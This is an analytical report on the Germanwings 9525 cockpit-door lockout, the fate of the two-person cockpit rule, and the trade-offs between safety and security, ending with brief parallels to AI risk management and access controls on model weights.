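# The Germanwings 9525 cockpit door and the conflict between safety and security in AI design

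## The crash and how the cockpit door lock worked

Germanwings Flight 9525 was a scheduled passenger flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. On 24 March 2015, its co-pilot waited until the captain had left the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend, and kept the door locked against him until the aircraft, an Airbus A320, hit a mountainside in the French Alps. All 150 people aboard died. Airlines had installed this kind of door after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers away from the controls.

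Understanding the case requires distinguishing safety from security, two words that people often use interchangeably. Safety is protection against harm from accidents, failures and incapacity, while security is protection against intentional harm. A cockpit door provides safety if a flight attendant can get through it when the pilots have passed out, and security if a hijacker cannot get through it. An insider is a person who uses legitimate access to do harm, as the co-pilot did. A lockout occurs when a protective measure keeps out someone who is needed to prevent harm.

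FlightGlobal illustrated the conflict between safety and security with an ordinary front door. A police officer might tell the owner to fit a lock, and a firefighter might tell the owner to remove it. According to The Conversation's commentary on the crash, *Germanwings flight 4U9525*, the two are hard to weigh against each other because engineers can model the probability of an accident but have no comparable model of a person's intentions. AI designers face a similar conflict because measures that keep thieves and attackers away from a model can also keep out the people who have to inspect or stop it. The cockpit door is the simpler case, and a full public investigation covers it.

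### From the captain's exit to the impact

The main account of the flight is *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the BEA, the French civil aviation accident investigator. Its times are in UTC, one hour behind local time.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:30:24 | The cockpit door opens, then closes three seconds later behind the captain |
| 09:30:53 | The altitude selected on the autopilot changes from 38,000 ft to 100 ft, the lowest available value, and the descent begins |
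| 09:33:47 | A controller in Marseille asks the crew about its cruise level and gets no answer |
| 09:34:31 | The buzzer for a request to enter the cockpit sounds for one second |
| 09:35:04 | The first of four calls from the cabin interphone sounds |
| 09:35:32 | Knocking on the door begins |
| 09:37:13 | A muffled voice calls for the co-pilot to open the door |
| 09:39:30 | The first of five violent blows lands on the door |
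| 09:40:41 | The ground-proximity warning starts |
| 09:41:06 | The aircraft hits the ground |

Someone outside the cockpit door cannot tell from silence whether the pilot has collapsed or is refusing to answer. The flight recordings show that the co-pilot was refusing. The selected speed changed repeatedly during the descent, up to the maximum the crew can choose, and the voice recorder picked up his breathing until seven seconds before impact. The BEA found no fault in the aircraft that could have contributed to the crash.

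### What the keypad and the switch did

The door had a bullet-resistant skin, and three electric latches locked it as soon as it closed. A handle on the cockpit side could release it mechanically, but the cabin side had only a keypad. A switch between the pilots' seats had three positions, UNLOCK, NORM and LOCK, and a spring returned it to NORM after each use. A buzzer sounded in the cockpit when someone asked to enter, and cameras showed the pilots who was outside. Airlines can set the system's parameters for each aircraft, so the figures below are the ones the BEA gives for the aircraft that crashed.

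Someone in the cabin entered the everyday code to request entry to the cockpit. The buzzer sounded for one second, and a pilot looked at the screen and decided whether to open the door. Holding the switch at UNLOCK released the door. Leaving it at NORM kept the door locked. Moving it to LOCK also kept the door locked, turned on a red light at the keypad, and disabled the keypad for five minutes. On the outbound flight that morning, with the same co-pilot alone in the cockpit, the buzzer sounded at 07:24:15 and the captain came back through the door 14 seconds later.

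A second code, the emergency access code, was for when nobody in the cockpit could respond. Entering it made the buzzer sound continuously for 15 seconds. If no one touched the switch in that time, the door unlocked for five seconds and then locked again. A pilot could instead set the switch to UNLOCK, which unlocked the door at once, or to LOCK, which cancelled the request and disabled the keypad.

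The door eventually unlocked if nobody in the cockpit responded, but a pilot could keep it locked by flicking a switch. This rule distinguishes an unconscious pilot from a conscious one quite well. It can't distinguish a pilot who is keeping out a hijacker from one who is keeping out the captain, because both use the switch in the same way.

A pilot could select LOCK at any time, whether or not someone outside had requested entry, and each selection started a new five-minute period. A pilot who selected LOCK and then collapsed would therefore block the emergency code for five minutes at most, but a pilot who stayed conscious could keep renewing the lock indefinitely. If the system lost electrical power, the door unlocked, so in that situation the design favoured access over keeping people out.

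A lockout took little effort. As a hypothetical example, if the co-pilot had chosen LOCK when the buzzer sounded at 09:34:31 and never touched the switch again, the keypad would have started working again at 09:39:31, 95 seconds before impact. A person who entered the emergency code at that instant would have waited another 15 seconds for the door, leaving 80 seconds before impact. At the average descent rate of about 3,500 feet a minute, the aircraft would then have been very roughly 4,700 feet above the point of impact. But a second LOCK at any time from 09:36:06 onwards would have kept the keypad disabled until the end. Even without one, the co-pilot could have cancelled the emergency request while the buzzer was sounding.

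Investigators could not positively identify any use of the cockpit door switch on the accident flight. In May 2015 the BEA flew a similar A320 near Hamburg and recorded the sounds of its cockpit controls to compare them with the recording from the crash, but the switch had no consistent acoustic signature. The door buzzer sounded at 09:34:31 for 980 milliseconds, the same length as for earlier routine requests. This was the first attempt to get in after the captain left, and the airline's practice was to try the normal code first. The investigators concluded that the buzzer was most probably triggered by the normal code. They considered the alternative, an emergency request that the co-pilot cancelled within a second, extremely remote.

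The BEA reported that the co-pilot kept the door locked despite requests through the keypad and the interphone, but not when or how often he used the switch. The buzzer never sounded again, and an unanswered emergency code would have sounded it for 15 seconds, so either the keypad was inactive for the rest of the flight or nobody entered a working code. The first seems more likely, given how hard people were trying to get in, but the evidence is inconclusive.

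### Why the cockpit had the last word

Before 2001, manufacturers designed cockpit doors mainly for privacy. *Flightcrew Compartment Access and Door Designs* (2002), one of the rules the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued after the September 11 attacks, describes how some airlines gave every crew member a key. This let a flight attendant get in to help if a pilot collapsed, but an attacker could also get in by taking the key. A team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants reviewed how stronger doors would affect other requirements, such as venting air in a sudden decompression and giving pilots a way out. The team judged those safety risks small given the danger of unauthorised entry, and the FAA agreed.

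The FAA's *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002) set the permanent standard. By 9 April 2003, cockpit doors had to withstand impacts of 300 joules, 50% more than the toughest level in an existing law-enforcement standard for doors, as well as a 250-pound pull on the handle, handgun fire and grenade shrapnel. The agency wanted a door that would hold off an intruder until other people could act, but did not expect it to be unbreakable. On Flight 9525, the door held off the captain, and the only other person who could act was the co-pilot.

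Congress had also barred cabin crew from carrying cockpit keys in flight, so they could no longer use a key to reach incapacitated pilots. The FAA therefore required airlines to give flight attendants another way in during an emergency, because "the consequences of not providing such access could be catastrophic". It also allowed systems in which a pilot could permit or deny entry, provided the control was within reach of the pilot's seat, and mentioned in passing that a flight attendant could sit in the cockpit whenever a pilot stepped out. An attacker can force a code out of a crew member as easily as a key, so a pilot has 15 seconds in which to refuse entry.

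When a commenter later raised emergency access again, the FAA left the rule unchanged, calling the existing requirements "sufficiently safe as written" in *Security Considerations on the Flightdeck of Transport Category Airplanes* (2005). International and European rules followed the same pattern, with a reinforced door that either pilot can lock or unlock from the seat. The European and American rules also provide for emergency access.

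The BEA found that the rules assumed threats would come from outside the cockpit. Regulators had considered crew incapacitation, and with that covered, they judged that security outweighed the remaining safety concerns. They had not fully considered a threat from inside, either when they first wrote the rules or when they refined them. The designers had therefore planned for a pilot who was fit and trustworthy and for one who was unconscious, but not for a conscious pilot who meant to crash the plane, as the co-pilot of Flight 9525 did.

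### LAM Mozambique 470

The assumption had already failed at least once. On 29 November 2013, LAM Mozambique Airlines Flight 470, an Embraer 190 flying from Maputo to Luanda, crashed in a national park in Namibia, killing all 33 people aboard. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2014) from Namibia's Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations, the first officer had gone to the lavatory, leaving the captain alone in the cockpit. Someone then lowered the selected altitude from 38,000 feet in three steps, to 4,288, 1,888 and 592 feet, the last of which was below ground level. The voice recorder captured chimes and repeated banging from people who wanted to get in. Test pilots reflew the last 12 minutes in a simulator in Brazil, and its behaviour closely matched the recorded data.

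The directorate published that interim report on 1 December 2014, less than four months before the Germanwings crash. It listed "threats emanating from both sides of the cockpit door" among the subjects under review but proposed no remedy for them.

The final report followed in April 2016, after the Germanwings investigation had closed. Moores (2016), in *Human tragedy of the LAM Mozambique air crash*, quotes its finding that the descent resulted from autopilot inputs by "the person believed to be the captain". An association of Mozambican air operators had disputed the earlier finding that the act was deliberate. According to Club of Mozambique, the directorate also recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation standards body, form a working group on threats from both sides of the cockpit door.

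It is harder to establish how common such cases are. The BEA searched its own and ICAO's databases back to 1980 and found 12 accidents and incidents that involved a crew member's deliberate act, a possible deliberate act, or a serious mental disturbance. LAM 470 is the only one of the 12 in which it describes a lockout. The investigators warned that airlines and crews under-report such events, and that court proceedings had blocked access to some medical information.

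### The designs that the BEA considered

The BEA considered several changes to the door that might have let the captain back in. Crew members could register their fingerprints and use them to open the door in an emergency. A pilot leaving the cockpit could carry a key that worked from the cabin side. The manufacturer could also move the reinforced door further back, so that pilots could reach the lavatory without leaving the protected area.

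The investigators rejected all three designs in a single sentence, saying each would either weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. They did not say which objection applied to which design, but it is easy to infer. A key would bring back the weakness that led American regulators to take keys away from cabin crew, since an attacker can seize it from whoever carries it. A fingerprint is harder to steal, but an attacker can still force its owner to the door. The enlarged cockpit has neither flaw, but it takes a lavatory away from passengers and helps only when a pilot would otherwise leave the cockpit to use one.

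One of the 12 earlier cases suggests another objection to the first two designs, though the BEA did not spell it out. In March 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight from New York to Las Vegas became incoherent and left the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain who was travelling as a passenger. When the flight's captain ran back and tried to enter his code, the first officer asked passengers over the loudspeaker to restrain him, and the flight landed safely in Texas. A fingerprint reader or a personal key would have given the captain who was endangering the flight a way back to the controls.

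The BEA also looked at an airlock that one airline already used. When a pilot needs to use the lavatory, a flight attendant closes a light panel across the front of the cabin before the cockpit door opens, to keep passengers from rushing the door. The investigators concluded that this would not have prevented the crash, because the pilot who remains in the cockpit can still lock the main door both electrically and mechanically. The FAA had decided in 2005 not to require a double door because a second door makes it harder to vent air in a decompression, clear smoke and get people out, and because refitting existing aircraft would be very complicated.

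The Conversation suggested a more ambitious door controller that would respond to the situation, for instance by opening the door if the pilot's heart monitor showed that the pilot was dying. This would improve on the emergency code only when a pilot is incapacitated, which the code already handles. It would not open the door if a healthy pilot refused to, because the heart readings would be normal.

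The BEA made no recommendation on door design because it considered an attack by hijackers a greater threat than a repeat of this accident. It gave no figures for that comparison. A German government task force had reached a similar position in November 2015. It recommended leaving the lock unchanged in the short term and studying structural options for future aircraft, such as a lavatory inside the protected area.

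The presentation that accompanied the final report, BEA's *Accident Airbus A320 registered D-AIPX operated by Germanwings on 24 March 2015* (2016), said more absolutely that no locking system can deal with threats from both inside and outside. This is right about who has the final say. If the person inside can always refuse entry, a malicious pilot can keep everyone out, and if someone outside can always enter, so can anyone who coerces or impersonates that person. But one design listed in the report, the lavatory behind the barrier, would have kept the captain on the cockpit side of the barrier. It was ruled out because its drawbacks were judged to outweigh its benefits, and people who give more weight to the risk of a pilot's deliberate act could judge differently.

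### Causes and recommendations

The BEA attributed the collision to the co-pilot's deliberate and planned act. It noted in its statement of causes that security requirements had made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the impact, but it focused on explaining why a man who was unfit to fly was on duty. Between yearly medical examinations, the system relied on pilots to report their own loss of fitness, and the co-pilot did not. The investigators named three factors that may have contributed: his probable fear of losing the right to fly, the lack of insurance against the loss of income, and the absence of clear German guidelines on when public safety outweighs medical confidentiality. Arnaud Desjardin of the BEA told reporters that several private doctors had information that the co-pilot was ill, but that neither the aviation authorities nor the airline received it (Euronews, 2016).

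A quantitative argument supports this emphasis. Aviation medicine accepts a risk of roughly 1% a year that a pilot will become incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. The BEA pointed out that this works only if the second pilot is in the cockpit and the first is not acting on purpose. It therefore proposed a target at least a hundred times stricter, 0.01%, for mental disorders that could lead to a deliberate crash. Most of the specialists it consulted thought that extensive psychiatric testing of every pilot would be unproductive. The BEA recommended closer follow-up of pilots with a known history, which it preferred to a new door, but acknowledged that this had not been shown to reach the target.

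All eleven recommendations concern medical fitness and the conditions under which pilots and doctors report problems. Four are about the rules for when doctors should inform the authorities about a dangerous patient. Two are for routine analysis of incapacitation in flight, and two are for measures to reduce the financial loss when a pilot loses a licence on medical grounds. The other three cover follow-up for pilots with a psychiatric history, flying on antidepressants under medical supervision, and peer support groups. The BEA referred the audience of its presentation to the European regulator's advice on the threat from inside the cockpit, which was to have two people in the cockpit at all times.

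## The rule of two people in the cockpit

The two-person rule, which is European advice that the BEA passed on, is easy to carry out. When one pilot leaves the cockpit, a flight attendant comes in and stays until that pilot returns. The door and its lock don't change, but someone other than the remaining pilot can now operate the lock from the inside.

If the remaining pilot collapses, the second person can see it, alert the cabin and let the other pilot in. This takes little more than knowing where the door switch is. If the remaining pilot means to crash the aircraft, the second person can try to open the door or interfere, which takes strength and quick judgement. The rule may also deter a pilot who would act only when alone. Both the Germanwings and the LAM Mozambique descents began only after the other pilot had left the cockpit.

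The swap keeps the door open longer, because one person has to come in before another goes out, and it lets passengers see that the door is about to open. The rule also gives more people access to the cockpit, and any of them might do harm. Fortune (2023) reported the arrest of an off-duty pilot whom the authorities accused of endangering a Horizon Air flight to San Francisco. The airline's parent company had authorised him to use the cockpit's spare seat. The case also supports the rule, though, because the two pilots on duty reacted quickly and the crew secured the aircraft.

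### Adopted, relaxed and dropped

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, first recommended the rule on 27 March 2015, three days after the crash. In *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015), a temporary recommendation, EASA asked airlines to reassess the risks of pilots leaving the cockpit, and then either to keep two people there at all times or to take "other equivalent mitigating measures". The second option allowed airlines to opt out of the rule from the start.

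Between January and March 2016 EASA surveyed airlines, authorities, crews and visitors to its website, and received answers from 3,784 respondents from 56 countries (EASA, 2016). Individual pilots gave 86% of the answers, and their views matched those of their unions. So that pilots would not dominate the results, EASA also analysed a smaller group of 268, made up of all 87 airlines, 22 national authorities and 65 trade associations that had replied, plus samples of 50 pilots, 35 cabin crew and 9 others. In this group 165 (62%) did not think the measure effective and appropriate, 81 (30%) did, and 22 had no opinion.

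Respondents who saw new risks in the rule most often named harm to security. Their favourite alternative was better medical and psychological checks with peer support, followed by changes to door procedures and a lavatory inside the cockpit. EASA warned that the respondents might not represent the industry, and its smaller group still included every pilots' union that had replied. The survey also measured opinion, not how often a swap went wrong or how well a flight attendant copes when a pilot collapses.

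The European Cockpit Association's position paper *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), published while the survey was open, sets out the pilots' objections. The association argued that a flight attendant would be unlikely to recognise, let alone solve, a problem such as a collision warning. Background checks on cabin crew can be less strict than those on pilots, particularly for temporary agency staff. More movement at the door gives an attacker notice and time, and treating pilots as people who need watching could make passengers trust them less. Many crews had also not been properly trained and did not know where the attendant should sit.

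Airlines can fix the training. The objection about collision warnings matters little when the pilot is unconscious, because the attendant's job is to get the other pilot back in. The objections about access and door time are harder to answer, since they follow from the rule itself. ECA also noted that the practice began before the Germanwings crash. On aircraft without door cameras or a remote lock, a flight attendant came in to check who was outside and work the lock, so the remaining pilot could stay at the controls.

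The association wanted EASA to leave the decision to each airline, and EASA did so on 21 July 2016 in a bulletin that replaced the one from 2015 (EASA, 2016). Airlines were now to assess the risk and decide whether they needed the rule. Claros (2016), in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, called the guidance "kind of loose" and pointed out that only some airliners have an easily accessible spare seat.

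According to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, EASA asked airlines to consider psychological and security screening of pilots, staff turnover, access to support programmes, and management's ability to reduce psychological and social risks. These factors all concern whether a pilot might turn hostile, and would not help an airline judge what happens when a healthy, well-supported pilot has a first seizure.

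Some German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. Kammüller and Kerber (2020), in *Applying the Isabelle Insider Framework to Airplane Security*, say this was because the cockpit door stays open considerably longer when one person has to enter and another has to leave.

In July 2018, Australia's regulator, CASA, let its airlines decide whether to keep the rule. It cited airline risk assessments which, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *CASA Tells Airlines to Decide Future of "Two in the Cockpit" Practice*, had found that the rule had a limited deterrent effect and did not further reduce risk. The second person could distract the pilot or knock a switch, and was away from the cabin in the meantime. The assessments found some benefit if the remaining pilot fell ill, but judged that the other risks outweighed it. The foundation's account gives no figures for the benefit or the risks.

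### The Lufthansa flight of February 2024

On 17 February 2024 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people on board. The captain left the cockpit for the lavatory at 10:31:30 UTC, and 36 seconds later the co-pilot, who had seemed well, had a seizure. A controller called three times and got no answer. The main source for these events is *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), by Spain's Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission.

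The captain returned at 10:39:27 and tried the normal entry procedure up to five times, thinking at first that he had mistyped the code or that the co-pilot was busy. A flight attendant called the cockpit on the intercom. The captain entered the emergency code at 10:41:52. Twelve seconds later, before the timer ran out, the co-pilot opened the door by hand. The co-pilot was pale and sweating. The captain took over and landed in Madrid about 20 minutes later.

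The recorded times show that the co-pilot was incapacitated for about ten minutes. For more than seven of them nobody was trying to get in, because nobody knew anything was wrong. AIN's June 2025 commentary *Will Secondary Doors Be a Flying Jail Cell?* blames the complexity of the door mechanism for keeping the captain out, but the mechanism can't explain the time before anyone tried the door. A shorter delay on the emergency code would have saved a few seconds, while a second person in the cockpit could have saved most of the ten minutes.

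The outcome also depended partly on luck. In the first 46 seconds of the seizure, the co-pilot switched off one of the flight-control computers, changed the weather radar's mode and pushed the right rudder pedal with 488 newtons of force. According to the commission, pushing the pedal far enough to disconnect the autopilot takes 450 to 500 newtons. The aircraft rolled 5 degrees before the autopilot corrected it. Dieter Scholz, a professor in Hamburg who annotated a copy of the report, points out that the radar control is close to the cockpit door switch. If the co-pilot had knocked that switch to LOCK, the door lock would have worked as if he were refusing entry, even though he was unconscious.

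Lufthansa told the investigators that it had dropped its rule requiring two people in the cockpit after determining that the rule did not make its operation safer. The commission disagreed, at least for cases like this one, concluding that a second person could have spotted the seizure quickly, alerted the crew and opened the door. It sent EASA a recommendation about reassessing the risks of leaving one pilot alone.

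The case also weakens the argument that better medical checks can replace a second person. Spain's aviation medical service told the investigators that an examination could not have revealed the co-pilot's condition unless he had already had symptoms. In one study the investigators cite, the rate of seizures was about one every four years among 10,000 pilots. The investigators also found three other flights on which a pilot suddenly became incapacitated and moved the controls involuntarily, twice disconnecting the autopilot. On all three, the other pilot was in the cockpit and took over at once.

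### The renewed recommendation of May 2026

EASA reinstated the two-person rule as its preferred approach on 18 May 2026. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites four events: the LAM and Germanwings crashes, the Lufthansa flight, and a 2012 Transavia flight on which the co-pilot had fallen asleep. The rule was a response to a pilot's deliberate crash in 2015, but in 2026 EASA argued for it chiefly as a way to prevent loss of control if a pilot is incapacitated while alone in the cockpit. For deliberate acts, EASA relies mainly on medical certification, psychological support and peer programmes, which it believes address the risk at the source.

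Little of the evidence about the rule's drawbacks had changed. EASA wrote in 2026 that two-person policies had not introduced risks that outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out. According to the commission, EASA had written nearly the same in 2016, in the bulletin that relaxed the rule. EASA now also cites experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the rule is mandatory, and a research project on how security measures affect safety. However, the 2026 bulletin gives no incident rates for comparing the two policies.

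The guidance is more precise about what the second person does, which answers some of the pilots' complaints. That person operates the door, avoids distracting the pilot or touching the controls, and knows when and how to raise the alarm. A flight attendant needs more than 12 months' experience with the airline and training on oxygen masks and pilot incapacitation, and may not sit in a pilot's seat. Senior cabin crew should stay in the cabin in case of an emergency there. Airlines should also plan the swap to keep the door open as briefly as possible.

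The recommendation is not mandatory, and EASA judged that the concern did not warrant a binding safety directive. A national authority may accept an airline's decision to do without the rule if the airline documents a risk assessment and other measures that achieve equivalent safety. The recommendation does not cover flights with fewer than two cabin crew, ferry flights, or aircraft with no spare cockpit seat.

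### A computer-checked model of the rule

Kammüller and Kerber examined the rule's logic with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In their model, the aircraft has three places: the cabin, the door and the cockpit. Bob is the pilot, Charly the co-pilot and Alice the flight attendant. A fourth identity, Eve, is an insider who can act as Charly. Anyone in the cockpit can bring the aircraft to the ground. To enter the cockpit, a person must come from the cabin and have the code, and the door must be in its normal state.

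Safety in this model means that crew members can get into the cockpit from the cabin. Security means that nobody can get in while the door is locked. The safety formula ends in "can move into the cockpit", and the security formula ends in the negation of that. The two properties are compatible while the door is in its normal state, but once someone locks it, security holds and safety fails.

The program confirmed that an ordinary flight can end in a lockout after three steps, all of which the policy permits. Bob goes out to the cabin, the door goes from normal to locked, and Charly, or Eve acting as Charly, is alone at the controls.

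Adding the two-person rule to the model was harder than it looks. If Bob leaves the cockpit before Alice enters, Charly is briefly alone and has time to lock the door. Kammüller and Kerber overlooked this in an earlier version and noticed it only when they tried to prove that the number of people in the cockpit never falls below two. Such a proof has to show that no permitted step can break this condition. Only a departure lowers the number, so the proof works if nobody may leave unless three people are present, which means Alice has to enter before Bob leaves.

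The earlier version had also given false reassurance. Its policy let a person bring the aircraft down only if at least two people were in the cockpit, and the researchers then checked the case in which Charly was alone. The proof succeeded because Charly, when alone, was by definition unable to act, but a real pilot can break the rule and fly the aircraft into a mountain.

With those mistakes corrected, they could prove that two people would always be in the cockpit. The proof that Eve cannot crash the aircraft still failed, because nothing in the model made another person's presence an obstacle to her. They had to add the assumption that the insider cannot bring the aircraft down while anyone else is in the cockpit. The proof then succeeds, because at least one of the two people is always honest. Isabelle guarantees that the result follows from that assumption, but whether a flight attendant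 could really stop a pilot is a question about people, and they assumed that one could.

Kammüller and Kerber describe a door that opens 30 seconds after someone enters the emergency code, a figure they took from an Airbus film. On the Germanwings aircraft the delay was 15 seconds. The difference doesn't affect their proofs, which do not model time.

### Intruders against insiders

The same paper compares the two policies informally. Let p₀ be the chance that a pilot is an insider who will crash the aircraft if left alone. Let p₁ be the chance that an intruder gets in and takes over when one pilot may stay alone in the cockpit, and p₂ the same chance under the two-person rule. p₂ is larger than p₁ because the door is open for longer under the two-person rule.

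Without the rule, the aircraft is in danger if there is an insider (probability p₀) or an intruder (probability p₁). If the two are independent, the chance of danger is p₀ + p₁ − p₀p₁, or about p₀ + p₁, since both numbers are tiny. With the rule, and assuming that a second person always stops an insider, the only remaining danger is an intruder, whose probability is now p₂. The rule is therefore better if p₂ < p₀ + p₁, meaning that the extra intruder risk, p₂ − p₁, is smaller than the insider risk the rule removes, p₀.

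Suppose, using invented numbers, that a billion flights without the rule would have 20 insiders and 5 successful intruders, a total of 25. If the rule stopped every insider but the longer door opening let in 15 intruders, the total would fall to 15. If the longer opening let in 30 intruders, the total would rise to 30, and the rule would do more harm than good. Kammüller and Kerber give no real values because they see no reliable way to determine probabilities this small.

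Their comparison, like their proof, rests on the weak assumption that an insider never succeeds when someone else is present. Three of the earlier cases on the BEA's list suggest that one can. In one, in 1982, the captain of a Japan Airlines DC-8 pushed the nose down and put engines into reverse just before landing in Tokyo. The co-pilot and the flight engineer tried to stop him, but the aircraft hit the water short of the runway and 24 people died. In another, in 1994, the captain of a Royal Air Maroc ATR 42 disconnected the autopilot and flew into the ground with the co-pilot beside him, killing all 44 on board, according to the investigators. A pilots' union disputed that finding.

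On EgyptAir Flight 990 in 1999, the relief co-pilot was alone in the cockpit when the Boeing 767 went into a dive. The captain returned within half a minute and pulled on his own controls, but the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic with 217 people on board. American investigators attributed the crash to the relief co-pilot's inputs without determining his reasons, while the Egyptian authorities suspected a mechanical fault. If the American account is right, the captain's return to the cockpit was not enough to prevent the crash.

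The people who failed to stop these crashes were trained flight crew. A flight attendant in a spare seat would probably do no better in a struggle over the controls. But a list of crashes cannot include the pilots who never tried to crash because someone was watching, so we can learn little from it about deterrence.

The attack on flydubai Flight 1073 from Dubai to Tel Aviv on 30 September 2026 shows that a colleague in the cockpit can also help by opening the door. The co-pilot attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe, and the United Arab Emirates' attorney general says he intended to crash the aircraft. The captain's presence did not deter him. But The Straits Times' *Captain of flydubai plane describes blocking axe blows as co-pilot attacked* (2026) quotes the captain's account of reaching for the knob that opens the door before he lost consciousness. Cranky Flier's *The Unsuccessful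 Downing of flydubai 1073* (2026), an airline blogger's commentary, credits him with unlocking it. People from the cabin overpowered the co-pilot after the aircraft had fallen 16,000 feet in 30 seconds, and two other pilots who happened to be on board landed the plane.

The attack also raises doubts about whether screening will catch such pilots first. *Flydubai-Copilot galt vor Cockpit-Angriff als Sicherheitsrisiko* (2026), from the German site airliners.de, cites American media reports that Oman Air had earlier suspended the man as a security risk. He still found work as a pilot at another airline.

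These cases suggest an extension of the comparison, which is this report's and not Kammüller and Kerber's. Let q be the chance that an insider succeeds even with a second person present. The rule is then better if p₂ + q·p₀ < p₀ + p₁. With the first set of invented numbers, the two sides are equal at q = 0.5, and the rule is worse if q is higher.

To account for incapacitation separately, let m be the chance of losing the aircraft because a pilot falls ill while alone, and s the share of those losses that would happen even with a second person there. The condition becomes p₂ + q·p₀ + s·m < p₀ + p₁ + m. The table uses the same invented numbers and adds m = 16 and s = 0.25 in the last row.

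| Invented case, losses per billion flights | One pilot may be alone | Two people always |
|---|---|---|
| Second person always stops an insider (q = 0) | 25 | 15 |
| Second person stops half of them (q = 0.5) | 25 | 25 |
| Second person stops none (q = 1) | 25 | 35 |
| Stops none, but incapacitation counts | 41 | 39 |

In the last row, the rule is worth having even though it does nothing against a hostile pilot. EASA's 2026 argument takes roughly this form, and it doesn't depend on how a flight attendant would fare in a fight. The Australian assessments had weighed the same benefit and concluded that the rule was not worth having. They emphasised distraction and accidentally knocked switches, which would add to the two-person column. Without real rates for any of these terms, neither side can show that it is right.

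An airline can change some of the terms, however. The United States has mandated secondary barriers, which shield the cockpit while its door is open. AIN cites an FAA estimate that fully effective barriers would pay for themselves if terrorists attempted a large attack at least once every 150 years or so. A longer swap behind such a barrier gives an intruder little extra opportunity, so the gap between p₂ and p₁ shrinks. A modest benefit in cases of illness could then justify the second person.

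## Access to AI models for outsiders, insiders and overseers

Few writers on AI safety or governance mention Flight 9525. Most of those who do ask whether a machine should have been able to take the controls from the co-pilot. That argument began within days of the crash, when Forbes claimed in a headline that artificial intelligence could have prevented it. A columnist for PJ Media (2015) replied that it might have, but only by "substituting one risk for another", as reinforced doors had done. The columnist objected that people now respond to accidents by centralising control, and preferred James Madison's idea of giving people in power a motive to check one another.

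Robot ethicist Patrick Lin argued in Gizmodo's *A.I. Pilots Are Not The Solution To Preventing Airline Disasters* that an AI pilot could have prevented the Germanwings crash only if it controlled the whole flight and locked every human out of the cockpit, so that nobody could press an override button. Because software and sensors fail, he wanted at least one human in the cockpit for emergencies. That human could still crash the plane deliberately, as the co-pilot did, so Lin in effect accepts a small risk of this in return for a backup.

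According to *The Ethics of Autopilot*, from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, Brian Green, who teaches engineering ethics, suggested giving autopilots more power, though he recognised that full automation turns pilots into monitors of a computer. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016), a paper on transport, suggests that an air traffic controller could have activated an autonomous system to take over the aircraft. About seven minutes before impact, the controller in Marseille called the aircraft and got no answer, so there would have been some time to act. But with such a system, anyone able to impersonate a controller could seize an aircraft from the ground.

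According to an automated summary on Summify, the physicist Max Tegmark draws a different lesson: the autopilot obeyed the co-pilot because nobody had given it even basic ethical rules, such as never flying into a mountain.

### Average cases and worst cases

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement that safety and security can clash in AI. It lists reinforced cockpit doors, passenger screening and air police among aviation's security measures, but its main text does not discuss the Germanwings crash.

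One explanation for the clash is that safety and security engineers measure risk differently. Safety engineers can often estimate how frequently an accident will happen, so they try to reduce the average harm over ordinary inputs. Security engineers expect an attacker to look for the weakest point, so they try to limit the worst harm that any single input can cause. A fault that ordinary users trigger once in a million uses adds almost nothing to the average, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time.

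Improving an AI system's resistance to attack can worsen its performance in ordinary use, and the reverse can also happen. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, makes the model harder to attack but can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. A tool can also work well in ordinary use and fail under attack. A determined attacker can remove a watermark hidden in AI-generated text, but the watermark still helps readers when nobody is trying to deceive them.

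The cockpit door only partly fits this account, because its designers overlooked the attacker who was already inside. Qi and colleagues also leave out insiders when they define security as protection against "malicious external actors", although they do give the example of an AI service provider that misuses its customers' logs.

Their longer list of security properties includes confidentiality, which keeps secrets such as model weights from people without permission, and availability, which lets authorised people use a system when they need it. By the standard of availability, the lockout on Flight 9525 was a security failure, because it kept out a captain who was authorised to enter. The list also includes auditability, meaning that people can check what an AI system does. A company that shows its model to nobody makes the model more confidential but less auditable.

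*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites the reinforced cockpit doors that the FAA required after 11 September 2001 as a noteworthy example of making rules after an incident, but does not mention Flight 9525. It proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a powerful model, a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could investigate and require all relevant developers to change their safeguards.

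The Germanwings crash complicates the example of the doors, because a rule adopted in response to one attack allowed the co-pilot to lock out the captain. But Ortega's broad definition of an incident might help regulators notice such side effects. If aviation had relied on a written claim that crew could always reach the controls in an emergency, the LAM Mozambique crash would have weakened that claim almost 16 months before the Germanwings crash. Ortega concedes that developers would have reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency could review each case before release.

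### Model weights and the people who can reach them

None of these works compares the lockout on Flight 9525 with the controls on who can reach or inspect an AI model, so the parallels below are this report's own. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Developers therefore try to keep criminals, competitors and foreign governments away from the weights, but some of their staff need access to do their jobs.

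Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tightened its security in May 2025 and announced more than 100 controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights. The standard it applied was aimed mainly at attackers without a state's resources and excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. The rules for cockpit doors had a similar gap, but Anthropic stated its exclusion openly.

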